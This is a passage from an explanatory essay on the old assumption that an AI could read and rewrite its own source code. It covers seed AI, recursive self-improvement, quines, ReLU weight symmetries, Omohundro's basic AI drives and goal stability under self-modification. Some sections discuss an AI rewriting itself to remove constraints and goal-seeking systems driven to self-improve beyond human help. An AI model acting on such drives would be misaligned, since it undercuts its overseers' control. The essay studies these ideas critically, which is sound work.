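# The assumption that an AI could read and improve its own source code

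## What is the difference between having one's own code and understanding it?

Many writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2000s assumed that an AI could read its own source code, see how its thinking worked, and rewrite the code to work better. People cannot do this with their brains, so these writers expected such an AI to improve itself much faster than people do. The AI systems that engineers later built are mostly neural networks, whose abilities lie in billions of numbers set by an automatic training process. Neither the developers nor the systems can read those numbers the way a programmer reads a program.

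Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, coined the term "seed AI" for the machine these writers had in mind. In *Re: AI*, a message to an internet mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build better hardware. This process, in which each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one, is generally called recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, illustrated the definition with computer memory. Engineering a faster type of memory would count as recursive self-improvement,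 but buying more of the type the system already has would not, because the system would perform better without becoming better at improving itself.

Yudkowsky's definition contains the word "understands", and his correspondent Rob Harris immediately asked what the word meant and how anybody would make a program understand. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: seed AI* (1999), consisted of a link to some design notes. The entry on LessWrong, a community website popular with people who worry about AI, by contrast defines a seed AI solely by the rewriting of its source code. It mentions understanding only later, as something that earlier machine learning had failed to supply.

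The phrase "access to its own source code" can refer to three abilities, and a system can have one without the others. Access means that a system can obtain and overwrite its own code, whether or not it understands the code. Understanding means that it can work out from the code what the code does and what a given change would do. Controlled change means that it can make the change and get the result it predicted. People have the first ability, in a way, without the other two. Nearly every cell in a person's body carries a full copy of their genome, but very few people can say what any stretch of it does. People also have little insight into how their own brains work. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists recursive self-improvement among the advantages an AI might have over evolved minds. In it, Yudkowsky remarked that a person can remember a birthday party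 but cannot remember the hippocampus encoding the memory.

Legibility is how well a reader can work out, from code or from a neural network's numbers, what a system does and what a change to it would do. The old expectation that an AI could read and improve its own source code assumed high legibility. Whether that expectation still holds depends on how legible neural networks are to people and to the AI systems themselves, and on whether an AI can improve itself without reading its own network.

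### What a language model consists of

Source code is a program's instructions in the form that programmers write and read. A neural network needs some source code to run, but most of what matters about the network is not in that code.

A network is a large set of small computing units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a widely used textbook, calls the result the unit's activation. The weights, also called parameters, usually include the biases. They determine what the network does and stay fixed from one input to the next. The network computes the activations, also called hidden states, afresh for every input.

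Programmers write the training code but do not choose the weights. The training code is an ordinary, readable program that repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Jurafsky and Martin set a few weights by hand for a classroom example, but point out that in real networks the learning procedure finds them.

Today's language models, which are networks trained to predict text, consist of weights and a fairly short program that applies them to an input. For the simplest type of network, Jurafsky and Martin write the whole computation in four lines: for each layer of units, multiply by the weights, add the biases, apply a fixed function, and pass the result to the next layer. Language models use a more elaborate arrangement called a transformer, but their running code is still tiny compared with their weights.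 This code is also uninformative, because an excellent model and one that produces gibberish from random weights can use the same program and differ only in their weights.

A model often runs inside a scaffold, which is the ordinary code, prompts and tools that let it act as an agent. For instance, a loop might pass the model's output to a text editor or web browser and feed the result back as new input. The code that runs the model, the code that trains it and the scaffold could each count as a current AI agent's "own source code". A competent programmer or language model can read all three, but none of them contains the skills the model has learned.

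### Why access is cheap

A program does not have to be clever to have its own text. Programmers have a game of writing quines, programs that take no input and print an exact copy of themselves. This one is in Python, a common programming language:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The part between the outer quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with a gap (`%r`) where the template itself belongs. The final instruction fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which exactly matches the line above. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one. A quine isn't allowed to read its own file, since that would make the task trivial, but an ordinary program can do so if it has permission to open the file.

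Quines are a special case of a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. *Recursion Theorem; Other Models of Computation*, a set of university lecture slides from 2010, has the informal version, that a program can have access to its own description, and the formal one. Let R be any program with two inputs, x and y. Then there is a program S with one input such that

S(x) = R(x, ⟨S⟩),

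where ⟨S⟩ is the complete description of S. In practice this means that a programmer may write R to do anything at all with an ordinary input x and the text y of some program: print the text, count its letters, search it for errors. The theorem then supplies a program that does the same thing to its own text. If R prints y, then S is a quine. If R counts the letters in y, then S reports its own length. The construction follows the trick in the Python line. S has a part that holds a quoted description of the rest and a part that uses the quotation to rebuild the description of the whole, after which S goes on to do whatever R would have done.

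The theorem covers programs that contain neural networks, because a full description of such a program includes its weights. At two bytes per weight, a network with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. An agent that runs on a language model can get the model's weights without Kleene's construction if it has permission to read the file and somewhere to put the copy.

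What S can do with its description depends entirely on R. The Python line reproduces itself although no part of it represents what printing is. No general method can supply the missing understanding for every program. In a 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of behavior, such as whether it ever stops. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or all lack. Hartley Rogers proved a close relative of Kleene's theorem that puts a similar limit on rewriting. For any mechanical rule that turns programs into other programs, at least one program behaves the same after the rule is applied, so no single editing rule improves what every program computes. Both limits apply to methods that must work for all programs. It is still possible to understand particular programs,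 as programmers do every day.

### One function, written as code and as weights

How much the form of a program matters is easiest to see in a very small case. Take two inputs, a and b, each of which is either 0 or 1, and a function that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In source code this is a single line:

```
return a != b
```

The sign `!=` means "is not equal to", and anybody who knows that can read off what the line does. The same function as a neural network looks like this:

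```
h1 = relu(a + b)
h2 = relu(a + b - 1)
output = h1 - 2*h2
```

Relu, short for "rectified linear unit", is the fixed function inside each unit. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0, so relu(3) is 3 and relu(-3) is 0. Jurafsky and Martin use nearly the same network, with a further relu on the output that makes no difference for these inputs. They use it because of the history of the function the whole network computes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the early kind, which could only divide its inputs with a straight line, cannot compute that function, because no straight line separates the points (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). This is why the network has two intermediate units.

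One can still read this network with a little effort. h1 counts how many inputs are 1, and h2 stays at 0 unless both are. The output is the count, minus 2 if both inputs are 1.

Now change the numbers:

```
h1 = relu(0.37a + 0.37b)
h2 = relu(1.9a + 1.9b - 1.9)
output = 2.7027*h1 - 1.0526*h2
```

| a | b | h1, h2 (round numbers) | Output | h1, h2 (rescaled) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
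| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.37, 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.37, 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0.74, 1.9 | 0.00 |

Apart from rounding in the last decimals, the two networks compute the same function, and they do so for every pair of numbers one might feed in, including fractions. (The line of code matches them on the four inputs in the table but not everywhere. If a and b are both 0.5, the code returns "false" and the networks give 1.)

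The reason is that relu(αz) = α·relu(z) for any positive number α. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that, as a result, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged in networks of any depth. In the example, α is 0.37 for h1 and 1.9 for h2, which gives 2.7027 (1 divided by 0.37) and 1.0526 (2 divided by 1.9). Any other positive numbers would also work, so infinitely many sets of weights give this function.

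Rescaling is not the only source of such duplicates. "Parameter space is not function space", as Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, puts it. One can list the units in a different order, which also changes nothing. And there are less obvious cases, which rest on the identity relu(x) - relu(-x) = x. Ramakrishnan gives a pair of networks with three units each:

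```
relu(x + y - 2) + relu(-x - 1) + relu(-y - 1) - 6
relu(-x - y + 2) + relu(x + 1) + relu(y + 1) - 10
```

Every sign inside the units is reversed and the constant at the end is different, yet the two always agree. For example, both give -6 at x = y = 0. Rescaling and reordering cannot turn one into the other. Ramakrishnan also proves that for networks with a single layer of intermediate units, this identity is the only source of duplicates besides the immediate ones that many other kinds of network share.

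The small network is still readable, since anyone who knows the scaling rule can divide out 0.37 and 1.9 and recover the round numbers in a minute. Source code can also be hard to read, and some programmers obfuscate it deliberately to protect their software from copying. Yampolskiy notes that this changes how the code looks but not the underlying algorithm. Both code and weights can therefore be more or less readable. But programmers who want others to follow their work choose sensible names, split the program into parts and add comments, whereas training adjusts weights only to give good outputs, and 0.37 with 2.7027 works as well as 1 with 1. Large networks are also harder to read for reasons unrelated to scaling. For example, a single unit often takes part in several unrelated jobs.

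### Changing the function on purpose

Suppose somebody wants the function to give 1 when at least one input is 1, so that (1,1) also gives 1. In the source code, they would replace `!=` with `or`. In the network with round numbers, they would replace -2 with -1, so that the output for (1,1) becomes 2 - 1 = 1. A person who has worked out what h2 is for can find that edit without trial and error.

The same edit in the rescaled network changes the last weight from -1.0526 to -0.5263. An editor who remembered the change from the first network as "add 1 to the last weight" would get -0.0526 instead, and the output for (1,1) would be about 1.9. The other three outputs would still be correct, because h2 is 0 in those cases, so anyone who tested only those three would think the edit had worked.

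When there are only four possible inputs, the editor doesn't need to understand why a number works, because they can try it, run all four cases, and keep it if the answers are right. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could run, so an edit to its weights can be tested only on a sample. An editor who cannot say why the edit works has no evidence beyond that sample.

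## What advantage was an AI expected to gain from reading its own code?

The fullest version of the argument is in the last part of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 and published in a book in 2007. He argues roughly that people cannot see or change the machinery of their own brains, and that they program badly because their brains did not evolve for it. An AI could have a sense for code, much as people have a sense for shapes, and could observe parts of its own thinking that people cannot observe in theirs. It could therefore find improvements to its design that people would miss, and each improvement would help it find more.

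In this paper Yudkowsky described a seed AI as "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", so the programmers had to build in its ability to understand itself. By 2006 he had changed his mind about many of the opinions in the paper, but in 2008 he still defended the core of the argument about self-improvement.

### What people cannot see in their own minds

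Yudkowsky wrote that people can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons. They also cannot observe by introspection how their brains store a concept, divide up attention or strengthen a skill through practice, so they cannot deliberately change these processes.

Yudkowsky blamed evolution. Natural selection tests random changes to genes and keeps those that help right away, so it almost never finds two changes that help together but do harm separately. For example, DNA has 64 three-letter "words", but they stand for only 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and a stop signal, so many words mean the same thing. If one of the spare words stood for a new amino acid, organisms could make new proteins. But the change would also garble every gene that already uses the word, so millions of other changes would have to happen at the same time. Engineers routinely plan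 coordinated changes like this, but evolution has no way to do so.

Deliberate thinking also came very late. By Yudkowsky's figures, modern humans had existed for only 50,000 to 100,000 years, which was too short for evolution to build complex new machinery around such thinking. He suggested, half jokingly, that this may be why people cannot reprogram their own neurons.

An AI's designers would know in advance that it was going to think about itself, and could prepare for that. Yudkowsky imagined an AI called Aisa that has rules of thumb for solving problems and can detect when it uses one. After many such observations, Aisa can predict when it will use a rule and what the result will be. It might then notice that a subprocess produces useful thoughts in certain situations when given more computing time, and start giving it more time in those situations.

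Aisa doesn't need its source code for any of this. A person who notices that they write better in the morning, and starts writing then, has done something similar. Yudkowsky expected an AI to go further and connect what it observed about its thinking to the code behind it, something people have never been able to do with their neurons.

### A sense for code

Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who draws a picture one pixel at a time, and thought this was why programs break so easily. The human visual system finds edges, shapes and objects in points of light before a person starts to think about the picture. Yudkowsky proposed that programmers give an AI similar machinery for programs, which he called a codic modality. It might cover the AI's programming language, the internal languages of its thought processes, and the machine instructions that its hardware runs. An AI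 with this sense might beat people at programming well before it matched them in general intelligence.

In an earlier message to a mailing list, *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) used the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A person reads it line by line, recalls what each line is supposed to do, and uses that to work out what the whole program does. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track and starts to reason about what the code should do instead of what it does. An AI with a codic modality would see all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, along with the larger structures in it.

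Programs often use pointers, values that hold the location of something in the computer's memory. A null pointer holds no location, and a program that tries to follow one usually crashes, so programmers have to remember to check for null pointers. An AI with a sense for code would notice a missing check as directly as a person sees the edge of a knife. It would also see when the check was unnecessary because no null pointer could ever reach that line.

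Yudkowsky suggested that one way to build such a sense was to run each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. The results would give the AI a blurry picture of what the line does. This is closer to testing than to reading. It works on any piece of a program that runs separately, however ugly the code, but it can still miss rare inputs, just as the editor who tested only three of the four cases missed the input (1,1).

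Yudkowsky argued that a program can rearrange code without having a sense for it, as a compiler does when it translates source code into machine instructions. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, likewise had no sense for chess. It searched enormous numbers of positions without noticing patterns that recurred across them, whereas Kasparov played by noticing such patterns. Yudkowsky also stressed that a sense can do nothing by itself, because the AI would still have to form concepts about what it saw before it could write anything new.

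People on LessWrong later disagreed about what such a sense would need to handle. One comment in *Sensory modality for code* proposed that it need only work on fairly straightforward code, because it would mainly be used to read what the AI's own programmers had written. Another suggested that "code" was the wrong word, and that the AI should be able to make sense of any description of a computation, whatever it looked like. The second ability would be much harder to achieve, and the tic-tac-toe example needs only the first.

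*Singularity and the codic cortex*, an article from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, raised the more basic objection that the sense would help with the bookkeeping in programming, which computers already do well. The hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program is about, and being good at bookkeeping does not make a system good at that. People already get better at programming by learning new ideas, and the article found no reason to think that rearranging the brain's low-level machinery would work better. An AI that substantially improved its own code would have to outdo many of the world's smartest specialists, each of whom had spent a career on one of the techniques involved.

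This objection seems right about where the difficulty lies. Yudkowsky had already agreed that concepts must come after perception, so the two sides disagreed mainly about by how much better perception would speed up the search for concepts. Neither had evidence on that, since nobody had built a codic modality. Even if the objection is correct, an AI that never lost track of what its code did could have a smaller advantage, which is that it could try out other people's ideas on itself quickly and with few mistakes.

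### Improving the improver

An AI that was better than people at programming would be a useful programmer. To explain how this skill could lead to runaway progress, Yudkowsky distinguished between weak and strong self-improvement.

In a weakly self-improving process, improvements build on each other, but the thing making them stays roughly the same. Human ancestors evolved this way. New genes for language and intelligence made further ones possible, but the process of evolution itself did not improve. Human knowledge has likewise grown exponentially because what people know helps them find out more, while their brains have stayed essentially the same.

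In a strongly self-improving process, the results also improve whatever produces them. Yudkowsky's example in 2008 was an AI that stores and retrieves its memories with some algorithm X. Finding a better algorithm than X is an ordinary programming problem, and the AI would tackle it like any other. But because the AI itself uses X, installing the better algorithm would improve everything it does with its memory, including its work on the next improvement.

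A toy equation shows what the difference could amount to. Let K be the amount of knowledge, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dK/dt = c·K,

where c depends on how clever the improver is and how hard the remaining discoveries are. If c stays fixed, K grows exponentially, as human knowledge has done. In a strongly self-improving process c changes as K grows. If c rises in proportion to K, so that c = a·K for some positive constant a, then dK/dt = a·K² and K reaches infinity in a finite time. If the remaining discoveries get harder so fast that c = a/K, then dK/dt = a, and K grows only in a straight line, which is slower than with a fixed c.

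Yudkowsky did not think such equations could describe a real self-improving AI, but the toy version fits a warning in the 2002 paper that strong self-improvement might start slower than exponential and end up faster. Yudkowsky also compared the process there to a row of dominoes, where how hard the first one falls matters less than whether each is close enough to knock over the next. One round of improvement may well lead to a second but not a third. By 2008 Yudkowsky expected that self-improvement would either stop almost at once or explode, because only a very particular pattern of diminishing returns would produce anything in between.

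A reader asked in 2008 how an AI would know what counts as a better memory algorithm. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would know what job the code did, which other processes relied on it, and why. Without this understanding, the AI would find it harder to rewrite itself, and human programmers would probably do most of the work. Yudkowsky made a similar point about people editing their children's genes to make them smarter. This would also be a loop in which each generation improved the next, but it would be slow, even apart from the 18 years each child takes to grow up, because nobody understands well enough how genes affect brains.

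### Advantages that need no understanding

Several of the advantages Yudkowsky listed for AI do not depend on reading code. One is more hardware. The human prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning, grew about sixfold relative to that of a typical primate over about five million years. Computing power was doubling every 18 months in 2002, and at that rate a sixfold increase would take 3.9 years. Another advantage is speed, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer chips take billions of steps a second. AIs might also pass memories and skills to each other directly.

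Another expected advantage was patience. Compilers understand nothing, but they produce better machine instructions than most programmers would write by hand because they never tire of tiny adjustments. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could apply the same effort to the larger features of its design. The Foresight Institute article responded with a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of working lines of code every day until he learned about loops, which make the computer repeat an instruction so that the programmer has to write it only once. The article argued that boredom is useful because it drives people to automate boring work, and that any intelligent machine would probably get bored too.

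Yudkowsky warned against assuming that an AI would have all the strengths of ordinary software. He wrote that a real AI would not be a computer program "any more than a human is a cell". The important features of an AI might be several levels above its code, just as those of a person are several levels above the cell. If so, someone who could read every line of the program might still be far from understanding the mind that ran on it.

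### Four levels of self-understanding

Yudkowsky proposed a scale of four "epochs for holonic understanding" to describe how far an AI had come in this respect. "Holonic" describes things that are made of parts and are themselves parts of something larger. For example, a memory system is made of algorithms and is part of a mind. The table sets out the scale, and its last column uses the example of an AI working on the part of itself that searches its memory.

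| Epoch | What the AI understands | What it could do to its memory search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which changes to the code leave the algorithm the same | Make the same search run faster, for example by not calculating the same value twice |
| 2 | What a piece of code is for, in simple terms | Replace a search through the whole list with an index, since both find the stored item |
| 3 | How an algorithm affects simple measures of useful thinking | Invent a new kind of search and test whether useful memories come up sooner |
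| 4 | How all its processes together produce intelligence | Add a kind of memory that its programmers never thought of, and fit it in with the rest |

Compilers are in the first epoch, and Yudkowsky did not consider what they do real understanding. The paper's example for the second epoch is a stack, a pile of items from which a program always takes the most recently added one. A programmer can keep the items in neighboring slots of memory, or scatter them and store with each item the location of the next. The code for the two looks different, but a programmer knows that both are stacks and can swap one for the other. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought that no existing AI could figure this out for itself.

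In the third epoch, an AI can measure how quickly a concept comes to mind and how useful it is, and can trace these measurements to particular algorithms. In the fourth, it can connect a general theory of intelligence to what it observes of its own thinking, and connect those observations to its source code and stored data. It would need both the theory and the ability to read its code, because otherwise it might not know what to change about its thinking or where in the code to change it. Because Yudkowsky included stored data, the AI would also have to understand how it stored what it had learned, not just the instructions its programmers wrote.

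The scale measures understanding, not success. An AI in the third or fourth epoch could invent new algorithms, but they might all be worse than the ones it already had. Yudkowsky therefore used separate scales for how much of the work the AI did compared with its programmers, and for whether its improvements led to more improvements. A system at the bottom of the second scale has a few fixed tricks that soon run out. A somewhat better system can keep improving but needs exponentially more computing power for each further step. At the top, some of the AI's changes make it smart enough to see kinds of improvement it could not see before.

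### The limits Yudkowsky put on the argument

An AI cannot help much with building an AI until it is already fairly intelligent, which Yudkowsky called a chicken-and-egg limit. A young AI would understand only small pieces of itself, and could improve them only where programmers had given it a clear measure of success. Its low intelligence would cause the same trouble with any other complicated system. For a long time the programmers would do nearly all the work, and the AI's contribution would be useful mainly as a sign of progress. Yudkowsky described recursive self-improvement as "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

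Yudkowsky also admitted he had no idea how intelligent an AI would need to be to keep improving without human help, or how fast it would improve after that. Understanding might not be strictly necessary, since evolution produced intelligence without it, although that took a very long time.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI could learn to redesign itself because people would already have done the same kind of work on it. If human programmers can improve an AI's source code until it is about as intelligent as they are, he thought it would be chauvinism to insist that this AI could never learn to do what they did.

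How much an AI could gain from reading its own code depends on how its programmers succeeded in building it. If they understood their design, an AI of equal ability could come to understand it too and continue their work. If they used a method that worked for reasons they could not explain, the AI could learn to use the method but would understand the result no better than they did. Yudkowsky assumed that AI would be built by people who knew what each part of their program was for.

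### How other writers used the idea

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems, set the most demanding requirements for a self-improving AI. In a November 2007 talk, he said that such a system has a model of its own program, the programming language, the hardware it runs on and the logic it reasons with (Omohundro, 2007). He said it also watches itself run, reasons about possible changes, and can alter every part of itself.

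Yudkowsky's seed AI improves itself because its designers wanted it to. Omohundro's main addition was to argue that any sufficiently advanced AI with goals would want to improve itself, whatever those goals were. An AI built to win chess games, for instance, would win more of them if it played better. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) explains that self-improvement would be so attractive because the system makes the change once and performs better forever after. The talk also notes a danger to the system, since a change that subtly altered its goals would make it act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. In the abstract of a paper from the same period, Omohundro added that goal-seeking systems would be driven to model their own operation, so on this account an AI that did not yet understand itself would have a reason to try.

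In a talk that September, Omohundro (2007) had claimed that the starting design does not matter. Neural networks, theorem provers and programs that evolve by trial and error would all end up as rational agents, because each would find and remove whatever made it waste resources. Suppose a system prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It could drive in circles until it ran out of gas. A self-improving system would notice the problem and fix it, perhaps before setting out.

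But a system that would benefit from fixing such a fault may not be able to fix it. It has to find whatever in its program produces the circular preference and change that without breaking anything else. Omohundro assumes it can, because he defines the system as one that already understands itself very deeply. For a neural network in particular, his argument shows at most that self-understanding would be useful, and leaves open whether the network could achieve it.

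J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and writer on nanotechnology, based his case for self-improving AI on how science progresses rather than on an AI reading its own code. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) asks whether any learning system can keep improving without limit. Many researchers thought none could, because every program built to do so had stopped improving. Individual people also reach a limit, but science as a whole seems not to, because other scientists can pursue the ideas that one of them is too set in their ways to see. If people can build a machine as intelligent as a person, they can also build a community of such machines that does what scientists do. This would require many copies of a good researcher, but the copies would need no special view of their own code.

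Hall was less worried than others about sudden change because there would first have to be many AIs as good as research scientists, and new theories would still take time to develop and turn into working software. Hall also guessed that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which looks like a poor guess now that language models write so much software.

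In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers made an argument that assumed even less. If people create AI by an extendible method, meaning one that can be improved to yield more intelligent systems, then an AI slightly better than its makers could improve the method further and build a successor slightly better than itself. It would have to understand the method but not necessarily its own mind. Chalmers pointed out that not every method is extendible. People can create new human-level minds by having children, but they cannot create much smarter ones by getting better at reproducing.

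In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, listed copying and editing among the advantages of digital minds. Much of the editing they had in mind was trial and error, which wouldn't require knowing in advance why a change worked. For example, they proposed changing how easily certain groups of simulated neurons fire in a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, to see whether its memory improved. They thought an AI with a modular and transparent design would be even easier to edit, possibly through its source code.

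Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of a seed AI to a much wider audience. In Bostrom's account, a seed AI would at first improve mainly through trial and error, gathering information, and help from its programmers. It would only later understand its own workings well enough to design new algorithms for itself.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who also wrote for the Singularity Institute, argued in a 2012 paper on the advantages of digital minds that a mind with access to its source code could modify how it thinks, but only if it understood its own architecture well enough to know which changes made sense. Sotala expected this to be harder for an emulated brain, which nobody had designed, but an AI's builders could deliberately make it easy to understand and even let it read its own design documents.

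## Why was the AI expected to have a readable design, and who doubted it?

Yudkowsky assumed that an AI's builders would understand its design, so the AI could come to understand it too. He also thought people should build AI this way for safety, even if other ways were easier. Eric Baum and Robin Hanson doubted that intelligence would have an understandable design, or that knowing the design would help much.

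### What a designer can do that evolution cannot

The genetic code is one of the things that evolution can hardly change because so much else depends on them. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) gave the example of the genes that lay out an embryo's body. A mutation in one of these can produce a fruit fly embryo without a head, which is why many of these genes are still the same in fruit flies and people.

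Programmers can go back and change an early design decision, along with everything that depends on it. They call this refactoring, and evolution never does it. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky expected an AI to start as a crude set of parts, but one that its designers had planned as a whole. Human ancestors, by contrast, had very elaborate brains long before they had general intelligence.

This sort of planning tends to produce a readable program. Someone who adds a memory system to an AI knows what it is for and will probably keep its code in one place. Later readers, including the AI, can use such divisions to work out what each part does. Yudkowsky did not think the human brain was organized so readably. In a 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he called it "spaghetti code", a programmers' term for code too tangled to follow. He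 also asked who would trust a "giant messy undocumented neural network", by which he meant a human mind copied into a computer.

All this assumes that people would design the AI's parts. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought they would have to, because he saw intelligence as many specialized parts that depended on each other, like the organs of a body. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything. He thought neural networks and simulated evolution were popular partly because researchers could use them without building anything else first. Given enough computing power, they could learn to solve any problem on which small changes led toward a solution, but he considered them tools and not substitutes for intelligence. Computing power turned out to matter a great deal, since today's language models come from training on a scale that nobody could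 afford in 2002.

By July 2006 Yudkowsky had withdrawn part of this argument. He wrote in a message to Baum that calling intelligence complex explained nothing unless one could say how it was complex. He still thought it had been "the right mistake", because it had led him to study many subjects.

### Objections to AI that nobody understands

In his 2006 chapter, published in a book in 2008, Yudkowsky asked how anybody can build a reliable machine when there is no general way to tell what an arbitrary program does. He answered that engineers choose designs they understand. A civil engineer needs to know only that one particular bridge will hold a 30-ton truck, not whether any given heap of steel would. An alchemist, by contrast, cannot explain why a mixture should turn lead into gold and not gold into lead. Yudkowsky thought that early researchers who expected a trained neural network to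 be intelligent were more like alchemists than civil engineers.

The chapter illustrates the danger with a story that Yudkowsky admitted might not be true. The US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 200 photos, half of them with tanks, and trained the network on 100. It then sorted the other 100 perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Testing on the other 100 photos did not reveal the mistake because they had the same flaw, but anyone able to read what the network had learned would have seen it.

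Yudkowsky used the story against Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognize human happiness, and that designers then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained on smiling faces might respond just as well to tiny pictures of smiles, and that a superintelligent AI might fill the galaxy with them. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network. Hibbard described reinforcement learning as only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. This is a fair defense of the framework, but designers who used a trained network for the motives would still need to find out what it had learned.

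In December 2008 Yudkowsky described a conversation with an admirer of neural networks, who thought it wonderful that they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky replied that people's ignorance of how a network solves a problem cannot be what makes it work. He went on to list five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

- run the best neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain
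- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet
- load a computer with common-sense facts
- copy a human brain neuron by neuron
- repeat evolution inside a computer

He granted that copying a brain or repeating evolution would eventually work, although evolution might need a computer the size of the moon. He was much more doubtful about the other three but did not quite rule them out.

Yudkowsky compared people who wanted to build AI without understanding it to people who wanted to build a flying machine and knew only that birds fly, when they needed the concept of lift. But inventors sometimes succeed with the wrong theory. The Montgolfier brothers, who built the hot-air balloon that first carried people in 1783, thought smoke lifted it, but they could try things and see what rose. Neural network researchers could likewise try different arrangements and see which ones learned well. This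 trial and error took them much further than Yudkowsky's comparison suggested.

### Checking an AI like a computer chip

People often told Yudkowsky that nobody could build a reliably friendly AI, because a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its code and remove any constraint. He replied in the 2006 chapter that an AI able to change its goals would not necessarily want to. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI that wanted to help people would have a similar reason to leave its goals alone.

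The AI could still damage its goals by accident. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of spoiling them. After 100 rewrites, the chance that they are intact is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the risk is one in a million per rewrite, the chance is 99.99%. An AI that plans to rewrite itself many times therefore needs a way of checking its changes that almost never fails.

Chip makers already had a similar problem. A chip could have 155 million transistors, and its makers could not fix it after selling it. They also could not test every case. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years. Engineers instead prove mathematically that the design is correct.

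Yudkowsky pointed out that neither people nor computers could do this alone. People would overlook errors in a proof of ten billion steps. A program that searched for the whole proof would fail, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. So an engineer chooses a lemma, a smaller statement on the way to the final result. A complicated program called a theorem prover then finds a proof of the lemma, and a much simpler program checks every step. A mistake by the engineer or the theorem prover wastes time, but the checker will not accept a false proof, however long it is.

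Yudkowsky suggested that an AI changing its own code might be inventive enough to find large new designs and careful enough to verify them, so that its goals stayed the same through a long series of changes. He offered this as one possibility and did not work out the details.

Engineers can say exactly what a multiplying circuit should do, which is to produce a × b for every a and b. They also know what each part of the circuit is for, which helps them choose useful lemmas when proving that it works. To prove things about its own design, an AI would need an equally exact statement of its goals and would have to know which parts of the design affected them. People can prove things about a neural network too, since it only does arithmetic, but they can't prove that it recognizes smiling faces correctly, because nobody has an exact definition of a smiling face.

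### What Yudkowsky recommended and what he predicted

The safety argument is a reason to build a readable AI, but not a reason to expect that people will. Yudkowsky ended the chapter by urging people to create AI as "the exact application of an exact art". Earlier, he warned that researchers might instead pile up working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combination worked, and wrongly believe that the result was friendly. He also thought that faster computers made this more likely, because people with more computing power need to understand less. The chapter therefore did not predict that the first powerful AI would be readable.

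The December 2008 post comes closer to a prediction. In it, Yudkowsky argued that work without insight is slow and tedious, and that people who hope to succeed without it usually have no good reason for that hope. On that view, builders who understood what they were building would be the most likely to succeed.

The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later separated the two questions. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" (a kluge is a clumsy contraption that works) and narrower algorithms. He contrasted this with autopilot software, whose makers choose a design that lets them guarantee certain things about its behavior.

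Yudkowsky's side still holds that people could in principle understand intelligence. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says this but adds that researchers are far from understanding it today. This may be true even if nobody can read the networks that companies train, because a good theory of intelligence would not by itself show where a particular network stores what it knows.

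### Baum: the top level may know very little

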